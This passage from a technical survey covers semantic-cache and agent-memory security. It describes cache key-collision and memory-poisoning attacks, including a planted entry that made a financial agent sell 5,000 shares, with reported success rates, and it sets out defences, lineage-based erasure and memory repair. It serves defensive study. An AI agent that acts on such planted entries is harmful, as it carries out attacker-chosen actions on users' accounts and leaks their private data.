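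Similar questions often need different answers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. Even with nobody attacking the cache, only 15.8% of the hits paired prompts that the benchmark counted as equivalent.

A poisoned answer in such a cache can do more harm than a poisoned document. A model may ignore a poisoned document it retrieves, as the agents in *MemoryDojo* did in most sessions, but a cached answer goes to the user without another model call. The chain of probabilities for stored poison therefore no longer includes its last factor, the chance that the model acts on what it retrieves.

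Some agents also cache plans and tool calls. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger of this on a financial agent that could place stock orders. When a user asked for advice based on recent news, the agent normally replied cautiously and made no trade. After an attacker planted an entry in the shared cache, the same kind of question returned a saved order to sell 5,000 shares, and the agent carried it out on the user's account.

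### Key collisions

The attack on the financial agent was a key collision, in which the cache matches two questions with different meanings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that a semantic cache's tolerance for paraphrase conflicts with its resistance to collisions. They compare the embedding in the cache to a hash, a short code computed from a text. In a secure hash, changing one character changes the whole code, so it is very hard to find two texts with the same code. A semantic cache needs the opposite behaviour, because a reworded question should find the same answer.

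They support this with a lower bound on wrong hits. Let $h$ be the share of all questions for which the cache returns a particular answer, and $c$ the share for which that answer is correct. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hit})\ge 1-\frac{c}{h}$$

If an answer is correct for 2% of questions and the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of those hits are wrong. With a strict threshold, $h$ may be smaller than $c$, and the bound then no longer implies any errors. The bound shows that loose matching causes mistakes, but not that an attacker can defeat every semantic cache, for which the experiments are better evidence.

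For each of 50 ordinary questions, the researchers sent GPTCache a malicious query designed to collide with it, then asked the ordinary question. In the stronger version of the attack, the cache returned the planted entry 86.9% of the time, and 81.1% of the responses showed the injected behaviour. AWS's caching service returned the planted entry in 80.6% of cases, and Azure's did so in 88.3%. In a test on an agent that cached tool calls, the hit rate was 90.6%, and the accuracy of the agent's answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%.

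The attack works only if several users share the cache. The researchers tested it with the exact question they had targeted, while a real attacker has to guess how customers will word theirs. But hiding which encoder the cache uses gives limited protection, because queries designed for one encoder still collided on a different one in about 50% to 87% of cases.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried adding a secret string to every question before embedding it. This cut the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked. Restarting the agent wouldn't help either, because the planted entry stays in the cache until it expires or someone deletes it.

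### Checking shortened versions of a stored question

A poisoned question has to resemble an honest one closely enough to match it, and it also has to make the model give a wrong answer. The second job usually takes extra words. Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for those words by deleting parts of the stored question. If a shortened version $s$ is closer to the new question than the full version $k$ is, the deleted part may have been planted. They call the largest improvement the deletion gain:

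$$\text{DG}(k,q)=\max_s\cos(E(s),E(q))-\cos(E(k),E(q))$$

In one example, the stored question was "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" and a new user asked for his death date in other words. Deleting the year raised the similarity between the two questions from 0.974 to 0.996. For a genuine paraphrase of a question about John Adams's wife, every deletion lowered the similarity.

Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" can also raise the similarity. A second test therefore checks whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, for instance by reappearing in it. The cache rejects a hit only if both tests flag it, and the model then generates a new answer.

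When set to reject about 5% of valid hits, the defence blocked 98.2% of key-collision entries and 95.6% of entries from another published attack. It blocked 82.0% of a third class, which the researchers wrote to read like natural questions. The end-to-end success rate of those attacks fell from 30.0% to 0.6%, partly because many of the unblocked entries had never produced the wrong answer. A language model used as a judge blocked only 72.3% of the same class and took 4.4 seconds per hit, compared with about a tenth of a millisecond or less for the deletion test.

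This speed comes from computing the embeddings of all the shortened versions in advance, which adds 11 to 104 kilobytes to each entry. If a customer's question contains a phone number, the cache then holds many more vectors of short private texts, the kind that embedding inversion recovers best. Staff who delete the entry have to make sure these vectors are deleted too.

The defence also has to check everything the attacker wrote, because some caches use only the last message of a conversation as the key and an attacker can put the extra words in an earlier one. An attacker who knew the exact wording of the future question and tuned the attack against the defence still succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the defence. Operators have to set the thresholds using their own traffic. With three other encoders, the defence blocked 70.5% to 79.8% of the natural-sounding class.

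None of this would catch the shop's wrong refund answer. Monday's customer asked an honest question with no planted words, and the agent gave a wrong answer because its memory contained an error. Zhang, Yao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the model answers every honest rewording correctly.

### Answers that outlast a deleted memory

To measure how often a semantic cache returns wrong answers after its sources change, Shah altered numbers in the source documents and then repeated earlier questions. A cache that checked only similarity returned wrong answers to 35.0% of all queries in one question set and 51.5% in another.

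Some of these errors were mistakes the model made in its original answers. In the first set, 37% of cached answers were wrong even when the sources stayed the same and the question was repeated word for word. After the changes, 56% were wrong.

Private data can outlast a purge in the same way. If an employee once asked the agent for Dana Reyes's number, the cached reply contains it in plain text. Anyone who shares that cache and asks a similar question may receive it.

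Some systems cache search results instead of answers, and the model writes a new reply from them each time. The saved results may include text that has since been deleted, so the reply could be outdated, although Shah argues that this cannot happen. Zeng and Jin (2026), in *FinCacheServe*, observed one such case in 2,230 requests to a system that cached only search results. In the shop, the model could still get the refund rule from a saved search after staff had removed the rule from memory.

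An embedding cache can make a deleted entry easier to restore, although it gives no answers itself. When the shop's nightly job reaches the helpdesk ticket with the false notice, it computes the ticket's hash, finds the old embedding in the cache and puts it back into the vector database. The job doesn't call the encoder, so an administrator watching the encoder's logs would see no new activity.

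The hash can also expose private text. Someone who knows all of a sentence except a phone number can test every possible number against the hash, as they could against a leftover embedding. If the cache uses an ordinary hash without a secret key, this takes less effort than comparing embeddings, and a match is almost certainly correct.

### Invalidating cached answers

Invalidation means making a cached entry unusable when its source changes. Zeng and Jin's FinCacheServe caches answers about company filings, which companies sometimes amend. The table compares it with simpler caches on 544 requests mixed with updates to the filings. An avoided model call is a request answered from the cache alone.

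| Method | Model calls avoided | Outputs based on outdated data |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 50.6% | 134 |
| Expiry after a fixed time | 9.2% | 126 |
| Exact text, with deletion when a source changes | 2.6% | 0 |
| Similarity and version tags | 39.0% | 0 |
| Dependency record (FinCacheServe) | 53.3% | 0 |

The last column includes new answers the model wrote from outdated search results, which is why outdated outputs could outnumber avoided calls under expiry.

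Expiry is the simplest method because it needs no record of an answer's sources. Shortening an entry's lifetime clears deleted content from the cache sooner, but also discards more answers that are still good. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes reusing an answer only while the estimated chance that its web sources have changed stays below a limit. That suits pages that change at a predictable rate, but an estimate based on an entry's age wouldn't account for the shop deleting a rule that morning.

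With version tags, each cached answer is stored with the version number of its sources. Deleting a source changes that number, and the cache then rejects the answer. If the shop uses one number for its whole memory store, deleting the refund rule invalidates every cached answer, including correct ones about delivery times. A separate number for each memory avoids this but requires recording which memories each answer used. In Zeng and Jin's test, version tags eliminated outdated outputs but reduced the share of avoided calls from 50.6% to 39.0%.

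Tags also help with requests under way during a purge. An agent may retrieve the refund rule just before staff delete it and save its answer just after they empty the cache. If the answer is tagged with the old version number, the cache won't reuse it. Without tags, staff should let such requests finish, or stop them, before emptying the cache.

Tenant partitions give each user or company a separate section of the cache. This stops one user's planted entry from reaching another and lets an operator empty a single section. Because fewer people share each answer, the model has to answer more questions and the cache stores many near-identical entries. Partitioning doesn't keep entries from going stale, and if the refund rule influenced answers to many customers, staff have to empty every one of those customers' sections.

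The partition key in Microsoft's example is the ID of the subscription that an application uses to call the gateway. If the shop's website sends all its requests under one subscription, its customers still share one cache.

A dependency record is the most precise of these methods. FinCacheServe saves the documents, tool results and model settings behind each answer, and indexes the answers by document. When a document changes, the system invalidates only the answers that used it. With 100,000 entries in SQLite and 16 answers per document, 95% of these invalidations took no more than about 63 milliseconds. The system has to collect the records when it first writes each answer, so a team that adds them later would have to empty its existing cache.

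The high share of avoided calls also depends on the subject. Questions about filings name a company, a period and a topic, which lets FinCacheServe match rewordings of the same request. Without that information, it avoided only 10.5% of calls. Customer-support questions are often less regular, so the shop would probably avoid a smaller share of calls. Zeng and Jin also didn't test the method on a cache spread over several servers, where one copy might receive the change later than another.

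Shah's system, GroundedCache, retrieves source text for each question and compares it with the cached answer. It reuses saved search results when it can and otherwise runs a new search. Its most effective check measures how many of the answer's words appear in the retrieved text. If the refund rule is gone from both the memory store and the saved searches, "300 euros" should no longer appear there, and the cache can reject the old answer. When sources changed, this cut wrong cached answers to 0.0% of queries in one question set and 1.5% in the other.

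However, much of that safety came from rarely using the cache. In the first set, the system answered only 4% of exactly repeated questions from its cache, compared with 41% for the cache that checked only similarity. The typical response took 4% to 7% longer than with no cache.

Both kinds of check can miss text the agent has rewritten, such as its note about Monday's refund "under the 300-euro rule". If the agent bases an answer on that note, a dependency record lists the note as the source, so deleting the original notice does not invalidate the answer. GroundedCache's search may also find the note and treat it as support for the old answer.

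## Erasing an entry and everything the model derived from it

The shop's note about Monday's refund is a derived memory, which is text the model wrote from earlier inputs or memories. Deleting the original notice doesn't delete the note, and private data survives in the same way. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who gives her assistant a new door code, 74200. That evening, the agent saves the code as a fact and includes it in a summary of her day. A week later, it uses that summary to write an entry in her profile. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message and it deletes only that message, the code remains in the saved fact, the summary and the profile entry.

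Ameur and colleagues measured how often models copy private details like this by planting invented secrets in long conversations and having language models write memories from them. A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 of 35 cases, and one with 7 billion did so in 60 of 71.

The memory software can also make its own copies. When version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software deletes a memory, it writes the old text to a history table. In one test, Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for related memories and deleted every match. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk, in files that included the history database. In an undated guide, Mem0 promises that its memory layer responds to a deletion request with "absolute physical data removal", but the default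 setup of version 2.2.1 does not do that. In another guide, Mem0 warns customers that logs, uploaded files and backups need their own erasure controls.

Asking the agent to forget something rarely works either. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests. They also ran each conversation without the request, so that they wouldn't count information a system had never stored as forgotten. They then checked whether unrelated memories survived and whether simple attacks, such as role play, could extract the deleted information. No system fully carried out more than two of the requests. The systems either revealed the information under these attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

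### Tracing what came from an entry

To erase every copy of Alice's code, the system needs the lineage of its memories, the record of which inputs and memories each one came from. Ameur and colleagues treat lineage as a graph. An input, such as a message or a tool result, has no parents. The parents of a derived memory are the inputs and memories that the model wrote it from. Alice's message is a parent of the fact and the summary, and the summary is a parent of the profile entry. An entry's closure consists of the entry and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly:

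$$\text{Cl}(s)=\{s\}\cup\{o : s\in\text{Anc}(o)\}$$

Here $\text{Anc}(o)$ is the set of $o$'s ancestors, meaning its parents, their parents and so on. The closure of Alice's message contains the message, the fact, the summary and the profile entry.

The software can record what went into a prompt, but not which parts of it influenced the model's text. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for choosing a new memory's parents. The sound rule includes everything in the context window: the new messages, any earlier messages shown again, and every retrieved memory. Under the attributed rule, the software guesses the most likely parents. In their tests, it picked the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new memory's. This produces much smaller closures, but a summary can repeat a detail from an item the software left out.

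A short proof, called context confinement, supports the sound rule. What a model writes depends only on its context, its weights and chance. The proof covers the memories outside the closure of Alice's message in the order the agent wrote them. When the model wrote the first of these, its context held nothing from the closure, since otherwise the sound rule would have made that memory a descendant. The memory's text therefore cannot depend on her message. The same reasoning applies to each later memory outside the closure, so once the system has erased the closure, nothing left in the store depends on what the message said.

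The proof assumes that no other input contains the same information. If Alice mentioned her code in a second message, that message and its descendants still contain it, so someone has to find and erase them too. If a company trains its model on customer conversations, the code may also end up in the weights, and changing the memory store won't remove it from there. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) argues for this reason that forgetting has to cover the weights as well as the stored memory. Erasing the closure also can't remove copies that have already left the system, such as an email in which the agent sent the code to a locksmith.

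### Destroying keys instead of copies

Even a complete list of descendants doesn't show where all their copies are, since some may be in free pages and old backups. Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key instead of the data. If the system encrypts each entry before writing it to disk, this also works on copies in backups that nobody can rewrite. However, a single backup of the key would undo the erasure, so operators have to store keys separately from the database, for instance in a hardware security module, which holds keys and limits access to them.

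The simplest scheme encrypts each entry with its own key. Destroying the key to Alice's message makes it unreadable, but the fact, summary and profile entry derived from it have their own keys, so anyone with access to the system can still read them.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a faster method for handling deleted vectors, called epoch key rotation. Each user has a current key, and an epoch is the period when that key is in use. When the user asks to delete vectors, the system encrypts them, destroys the key and creates a new one for later entries. For 500 vectors this took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for encrypting each vector separately and 2.25 seconds for rebuilding the index.

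The encryption happens only at deletion, so it doesn't protect earlier copies. An intruder who copied the index file the day before can still reconstruct text from its vectors. For the vectors on disk, encryption has much the same effect as overwriting them with random bytes. The encrypted vectors also stay in the search graph, and with them there, searches in the test found 90.4% of the correct top ten results.

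Epoch key rotation also produces a signed record of the user's ID, the old and new epochs, and the time, which an auditor can check. The record is evidence that the operator logged a rotation, but it can't prove that no copy of the old key exists.

Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues built, encrypts entries from the start and makes the key of each derived memory depend on its parents' keys. Every entry $o$ has a random public tag $t_o$, and the system holds a secret state $S$. The key is

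$$k_o=\begin{cases}F(S,t_o) & \text{if } o \text{ is an input}\\ H(k_{p_1},\dots,k_{p_m},F(S,t_o)) & \text{if } o \text{ has parents } p_1,\dots,p_m\end{cases}$$

The function $F$ turns the secret state and a tag into a value that looks random. $H$ combines several keys into a new one, which nobody can compute if any of the original keys is missing.

$F$ is puncturable, meaning the system can permanently give up the ability to compute it for one tag while still being able to compute it for all others. The system does this with a tree of random-looking values called seeds. The secret state starts as a single seed at the root. Hashing a seed together with a 0 gives the seed of its left branch, and hashing it with a 1 gives the seed of its right branch. To compute $F$ for a tag, the system starts at the root and follows the tag's digits. Hashing works in only one direction, so nobody can recover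 a seed from the ones below it.

Suppose tags have three digits and Alice's message has the tag 010. The path from the root to this tag passes through 0 and 01. To forget the message, the system computes the seeds that branch off this path, keeps them, and destroys every seed on the path, including the root.

| Seed the system keeps | Tags it can still compute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
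| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 011 | 011 |

The system can still compute $F$ for seven of the eight tags, but it can't compute it for 010 from any combination of the remaining seeds. Without the key to Alice's message, it can't compute the keys to the fact and the summary. Without the summary's key, it can't compute the key to the profile entry. Every copy of all four becomes unreadable at once, and the system doesn't have to find any of the copies.

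Real tags have 32 digits, so each deletion adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes. The system can periodically re-encrypt all the entries it can still read, using a fresh root, and start again with a single seed. This took about a minute for a million entries. Each derived memory also has its own tag, so an operator can erase a false summary and its descendants without losing the messages it came from.

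Linera treats embeddings as derived data too. It stores vectors in encrypted blocks of up to 64, and the key to each block depends on the keys of all its members. Before forgetting Alice's message, Linera decrypts the blocks that contain her closure. Afterwards it saves the remaining vectors in new blocks with new keys, and old copies of the blocks become unreadable. This design makes searches slower because Linera scans every vector instead of following an HNSW graph. With a million entries, a search took 326 milliseconds.

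Ameur and colleagues prove that Linera protects forgotten entries from an attacker who holds every encrypted file ever written and later obtains the current secret state. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who copied the secret state before the deletion, or whatever is in RAM at the moment of deletion. Linera keeps recently used keys in RAM to save work. It drops the keys of a forgotten closure, but traces of them may remain. The parent links are unencrypted, so an intruder can see that a forgotten entry existed and how many memories came from it.

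### What an attacker could still recover

Ameur and colleagues compared these methods on ten very long conversations between two people, with 5,953 turns in 272 sessions. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote the memories in two ways. In one run, it wrote a summary and several facts after each session, with some earlier memories in its context. In the other, it extracted up to three facts from every four turns, without reading anything else. The user then asked the system to forget the 71 messages that contained planted secrets, and the attacker received every file and the system's current keys. The table gives the number of secrets the attacker recovered.

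| Method | Memories from whole sessions | Memories from four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion (rows deleted, vectors soft-deleted) | 70 | 70 |
| One key per entry, or epoch keys | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 |

The epoch scheme in this test differed from the original proposal. It encrypted entries as the system wrote them, with one key for every five sessions. When an entry was deleted, the scheme re-encrypted the rest of that epoch under a new key. This also protects old backups, but the scheme re-encrypts summaries of the deleted message along with everything else, so they stay readable.

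A secret counted as recovered if the attacker could use a leftover vector to pick the right sentence out of 100 candidates, or could read a descendant of the secret, even one that mentioned only the topic, such as "door code", and not the number. For memories from whole sessions, the exact secret was readable in 60 of the 67 cases under separate or epoch keys. All 13 leaks under the attributed rule revealed only the topic.

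The comparison also favours Linera because the other methods erased only the message the user had named, as their designs intend. The 67 secrets were recovered because these methods had no record of which entries derived from that message, not because their encryption was weak. A system with one key per entry and a complete record of derived entries could destroy those entries' keys one at a time, and should then do as well as Linera.

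Linera saves that work, but it builds its keys from the parent links, so it needs an equally complete record. If an agent reads a notes file through an ordinary file tool instead of the memory software, the link is missing. A memory written from that file then keeps a working key after the file's source is gone.

### How far one deletion reaches

The sound rule erases many memories that contain nothing private. In the test with 35 secrets, Linera erased 526 entries under the sound rule and 56 under the attributed rule. The sound rule erases a summary of Alice's day even if the model left out her door code, because her message was in the context.

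The loss depends on the number of input turns behind each memory, called its fan-in, $f$. This includes turns that reached the model indirectly, through an earlier summary. A memory survives only if users forget none of those turns. If users forget a random share $p$ of all turns, then

$$P(\text{survives})\approx(1-p)^f$$

With $f=4$ and $p=0.01$, this is $0.99^4 \approx 0.961$, so forgetting 1% of turns erases about 3.9% of such memories. With $f=126$, it is $0.99^{126} \approx 0.282$, so forgetting the same share of turns erases about 72%.

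Real memories vary in fan-in, which matters when the average is high. Suppose half the memories come from 2 turns each and half from 250, for an average of 126. At $p=0.01$, about 98% of the first half and 8% of the second survive. The total loss is about 47%, much less than the 72% calculated from the average. Early memories usually have a low fan-in because there was little history to draw on. The table compares what Ameur and colleagues measured after forgetting 1% of turns with the formula's results, first using the average fan-in and then the actual spread.

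| Model and memory style | Average fan-in | Erased, from the average | Erased, from the actual spread | Erased, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, four-turn windows | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, whole sessions | 126.2 | 71.9% | 67.3% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, four-turn windows | 3.8 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, whole sessions | 181.5 | 83.9% | 77.2% | 73.0% |

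The 7-billion-parameter model processed all ten conversations, while the smaller model's figures come from two of them. On another test set with much shorter histories, the average fan-in for whole sessions was only 11.1, and forgetting 1% of turns erased 10.4% of memories. A long-running agent that keeps summarising its own summaries would therefore lose the largest share of its memories when entries are erased.

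Common default settings can produce a high fan-in, where each memory is derived from many messages. Mem0 includes the last ten messages when it prompts the model to extract facts. When Ameur and colleagues added Linera to Mem0 and erased two of six messages, only one of the 11 memories remained. In a run with 60 messages, 3 of 130 memories remained.

### Rewriting lost memories and using shorter windows

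Much of this loss is temporary if the original messages are still in the store. The model can re-derive the affected summaries and facts by rewriting them from the messages and memories that survive. The new memories can't contain anything from the forgotten message, because the model doesn't read it during re-derivation.

Ameur and colleagues measured the effect by asking the agent questions whose answers were in messages the user had not erased. The agent could search only its derived memories. The researchers scored its answers out of 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model under the sound rule.

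| State of the memory | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| 1% of turns forgotten | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| 1% forgotten, lost memories rewritten | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| 10% of turns forgotten | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| 10% forgotten, lost memories rewritten | 27.3 | 31.9 |

Rewriting restored almost all the lost quality in both setups, but it took less work with short windows. After 1% of turns were deleted, the model had to reprocess 169 sessions in the whole-session setup, which took 19 minutes on one GPU, compared with 57 four-turn windows in the short-window setup.

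Answers were better with short windows even before anything was erased. This may be because a small model drops details when it summarises a long session. A more capable model might drop fewer, so the advantage may not carry over to the models companies use today. A four-turn window is also too short for a memory that has to connect events from different weeks, such as a customer's three complaints about the same jacket.

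Short windows make lineage more important, because the model tends to copy short passages closely. With four-turn windows, it copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 68 of 71 cases, compared with 60 for whole sessions. An operator who shortens the windows but still deletes only the original message may therefore leave more secrets behind.

Rebuilding a summary also requires the operator to keep the original messages. If the shop deletes its chat transcripts once the agent has summarised them, it holds less private data but cannot rebuild a summary.

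### Tracing lineage without encryption

An operator can also use lineage to delete entries in an ordinary database. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, tested commercial assistants and found that deleting one copy of a fact left others behind. In Microsoft's Copilot, for example, removing a fact from the saved memories left it in the chat history, and the assistant used it again. Ohrimenko also introduces DeLLM, which sits between the user and the model, chooses what goes into each prompt, and records every message it includes as a parent of the reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM follows these links and removes every reply that depended on it.

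Most chat systems include the latest exchange in each new prompt. Every reply then derives from all the earlier ones, so deleting an early message and everything derived from it would erase the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by including only up to five of the most relevant earlier messages, all above a minimum similarity. This sometimes leaves out something useful. On one set of questions about long conversations, DeLLM answered 79% correctly, compared with 84% for the same model given the whole conversation.

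Ohrimenko tested deletion with facts about fictional authors. Using GPT-5-nano, DeLLM answered 92.5% of questions about the facts correctly before the deletion and 37.5% afterwards. The same model without memory scored 35%, so most of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses. DeLLM's accuracy on facts the user wanted to keep rose from 76.3% to 85.3%. When an ordinary agent with memory was asked to forget the same facts, its accuracy on them rose from 89% to 95%, perhaps because each request repeated the fact it was meant to remove.

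Searching for similar messages and deleting the matches works much less well than tracking lineage. In a smaller test, matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a search so broad that accuracy on the facts to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%. But DeLLM doesn't record links between the user's own messages. If one message says that the user lives in Paris and another mentions running along the Seine, deleting the first leaves the second. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the system is about to delete so they can correct the selection.

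In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that withdraws an entry and everything derived from it before repairing anything, so that no task can use an outdated summary in the meantime. The system then rebuilds what it can from the surviving sources and returns only the versions that pass its checks. In their tests, six existing memory systems that don't track lineage left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after a source changed or disappeared. MemoRepair left none, provided that its lineage record was complete.

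Small gaps in that record can leave many derived items available after a deletion. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a summary from the deletion process, along with everything the agent later wrote from it. An operator who adds lineage tracking to an existing store can't rely on it for older memories, because nobody recorded what they were derived from.

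MemoRepair also shows that withdrawing entries from the store does little to remove what a model's weights learned from them. In one test, which used a model fine-tuned on an agent's tool-use records, withdrawing the affected entries raised the share of deleted material the model suppressed from 8.7% to only 12.5%. Withdrawing the entries and also retraining the model to forget the material raised the share to 86.4%.

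These systems stop the agent from using deleted entries but don't protect the files. DeLLM counts messages as deleted even if the database only marks them as unavailable, and its test version used PostgreSQL, where deleted rows remain until cleanup. Ameur and colleagues mention ForgetAgent, which deletes entries across several layers of memory and issues receipts, but they note that such methods depend on the store working as promised afterwards. Neither the mark nor the receipt prevents someone who steals the disk from reading any data still on it.

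A session that is still running needs separate treatment, because the erased text may remain in its context, plans and summaries. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the stored memory did not change what a running session revealed. Telling the agent to forget only hid the information, and a set of six probing questions always brought it out. When they removed the original text from the session, the agent still acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of runs, because its own summary contained a paraphrase of it.

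Their remedy is to go back to the state just before the information arrived and replay the session without it. If the information entered at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, the agent has to repeat $T-\tau+1$ steps, which is 20 steps for information that arrived at step 81 of 100. The method needs a saved record of the session, and it can't take back an email or a payment the agent has already sent. Terminating the agent discards the running state without replay, but resuming from a checkpoint saved after step 81 would bring the information back.

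## Repairing a poisoned memory without wiping it

The shop wants to remove the refund rule but keep what its agent has learned over several months about slow couriers and open complaints. Selective repair means removing or neutralising poisoned memories while keeping the good ones.

The usual incident response steps of patching the faulty component, changing credentials and restarting the agent all leave the poison in place (Singh and Singhal, 2026). Staff have to change the memory store itself, and the table compares the ways to do that.

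| Method | What staff need to know | What the agent loses | What can stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the store | Nothing about the attack | Every memory | Poison in caches and other stores |
| Restore a snapshot | A date before the poison arrived | Everything it learned since | Poison older than the snapshot |
| Delete by source | Where each entry came from | Good entries from the same source | Poison inside trusted entries |
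| Ask the agent to clean up | Where the genuine rules are | Whatever it deletes by mistake | Whatever it mistakes for genuine |
| Trace dependencies | Which entry is poisoned and what used it | Little, if the record is accurate | Effects missing from the record |
| Lower the entry's search weight | Nothing in advance | Good entries that look unusual | All of the text |

### Restoring a snapshot

*ChronoMem* (2026) applies version control to an agent's memory. Each write saves a snapshot of the whole memory. A rollback makes an earlier snapshot current, and later reads return only that version. On two benchmarks with long histories, agents had to answer questions and write summaries as if they had never seen the later updates. With ChronoMem, they did about 10 percentage points better on average than with the strongest method that lacked whole snapshots. Telling a model to disregard later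 updates, or searching for similar snippets, was less reliable than rollback.

These tests don't show how staff would find out when an attack began. If the false notice entered the shop's memory in session 7 and staff discover it after session 40, they can restore $M_6$, the memory after session 6. That removes the rule along with everything the agent learned in the last 34 sessions. If they wrongly date the attack to session 9 and restore $M_8$, the restored memory still contains the rule.

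A restored snapshot also has to respect deletions made after it. Lin and colleagues express this as a requirement:

$$L(\text{rollback}(M_t,t_0))=P_t(L(M_{t_0}))$$

Here $M_t$ is the current memory, $t_0$ is the time of the snapshot, and $L$ picks out the part of memory the agent can use. $P_t$ applies the deletions and access rules in force today. The rollback doesn't rewind the audit log, so the record of a deletion request survives.

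### Deleting by source

If every entry records where it came from, staff can delete everything from a source they no longer trust. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes a common format for agent memory in which each entry can name its source. To test whether this helps after an attack, Munirathinam used a companion benchmark called PurgeBench. It plants 30 poisoned entries in a store, applies a recovery procedure and calculates a score called recovery completeness:

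$$RC=\frac{2\times ER\times UR}{ER+UR}\times RR$$

$ER$ measures how much of the poison the procedure removes, $UR$ how much useful memory it keeps, and $RR$ how well the store resists the poison's return. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $ER$ and $UR$, which is zero if either is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A hypothetical procedure with an $ER$ of 0.8, a $UR$ of 0.9 and an $RR$ of 0.5 would score about 0.42.

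Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven procedures. It removed direct, laundered, dormant and procedural poison, four of the five classes. Agent Memory Guard, a set of content detectors, scored only 0.036. It looks for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, and a plausible false fact contains neither.

In the fifth class, which Munirathinam calls entangled, a harmful instruction sits inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. If a manager's real note about exchanges also contained the refund rule, deleting the note would lose the exchange policy, and keeping it would leave the rule active. No automatic procedure except wiping the store removed any of these entries. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines them, hiding them from the agent until a person reviews them.

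The test was small, with only thirty entries, and Munirathinam designed both the format and the benchmark. It also used only one of the five databases that memorywire supports. On another, Cognee, deleting an entry by its ID does nothing, because Cognee doesn't reveal the ID needed to delete it. The source field is also optional, so staff can't delete an entry by source if the agent left that field blank.

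### What recording sources costs

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how much source records help with repair and how much they get in the way of ordinary work. Six models each played a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, looking up details such as payout accounts and billing contacts. Each run had 30 planted items in outside documents, and five runs gave 150 per model. Motwani compared three setups:

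- **No defence.** The agent's notes carried no source.
- **Labels.** The model could see whether each memory was trusted and which documents it came from, but could ignore this.
- **Enforcement.** The software also stopped untrusted memories from triggering an action unless the user confirmed it, and never merged them with trusted ones.

At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that had carried a planted item. None of the saved items remained in memory when the agent's notes were labeled with their source document. Without labels, 67% to 93% remained, depending on the model, because the notes didn't record which document they came from. The rest had already been overwritten.

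Motwani didn't measure how many good memories the retraction removed. Because the labels applied to whole sessions, the retraction would also have removed any genuine fact that the agent noted after reading a planted document.

The table gives the share of planted items that caused a wrong action and then, for runs with no attack, the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without asking the user anything.

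| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: labels | Attacks: enforcement | Unaided: no defence | Unaided: labels | Unaided: enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
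| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

All six models fell to 86% under enforcement because Motwani built each run to include 15 genuine details that arrived only in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. The agent had to check each one with the user before first acting on it, which affected 15 of 105 requests. After that, the detail counted as the user's own statement. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent relies on, and a shop that handles the same few suppliers every week would soon stop noticing it.

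Labels without enforcement caused more problems for the cautious models. Every five sessions, the memory system merged entries on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. It merged the user's own answers with untrusted notes, so the answers lost their trusted status and later expired, and the agent asked again. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already given.

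The few attacks that succeeded under enforcement all needed the simulated user to approve a false value. That user approved one in ten false values. When Motwani raised this to one in two, the attack success rate on Llama rose from about 5% to 15%. The simulated user also always knew the right answer, and the planted texts weren't adapted to the defence, so there could be more successful attacks and more wasted questions in a real deployment.

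### Asking the agent to clean its own memory

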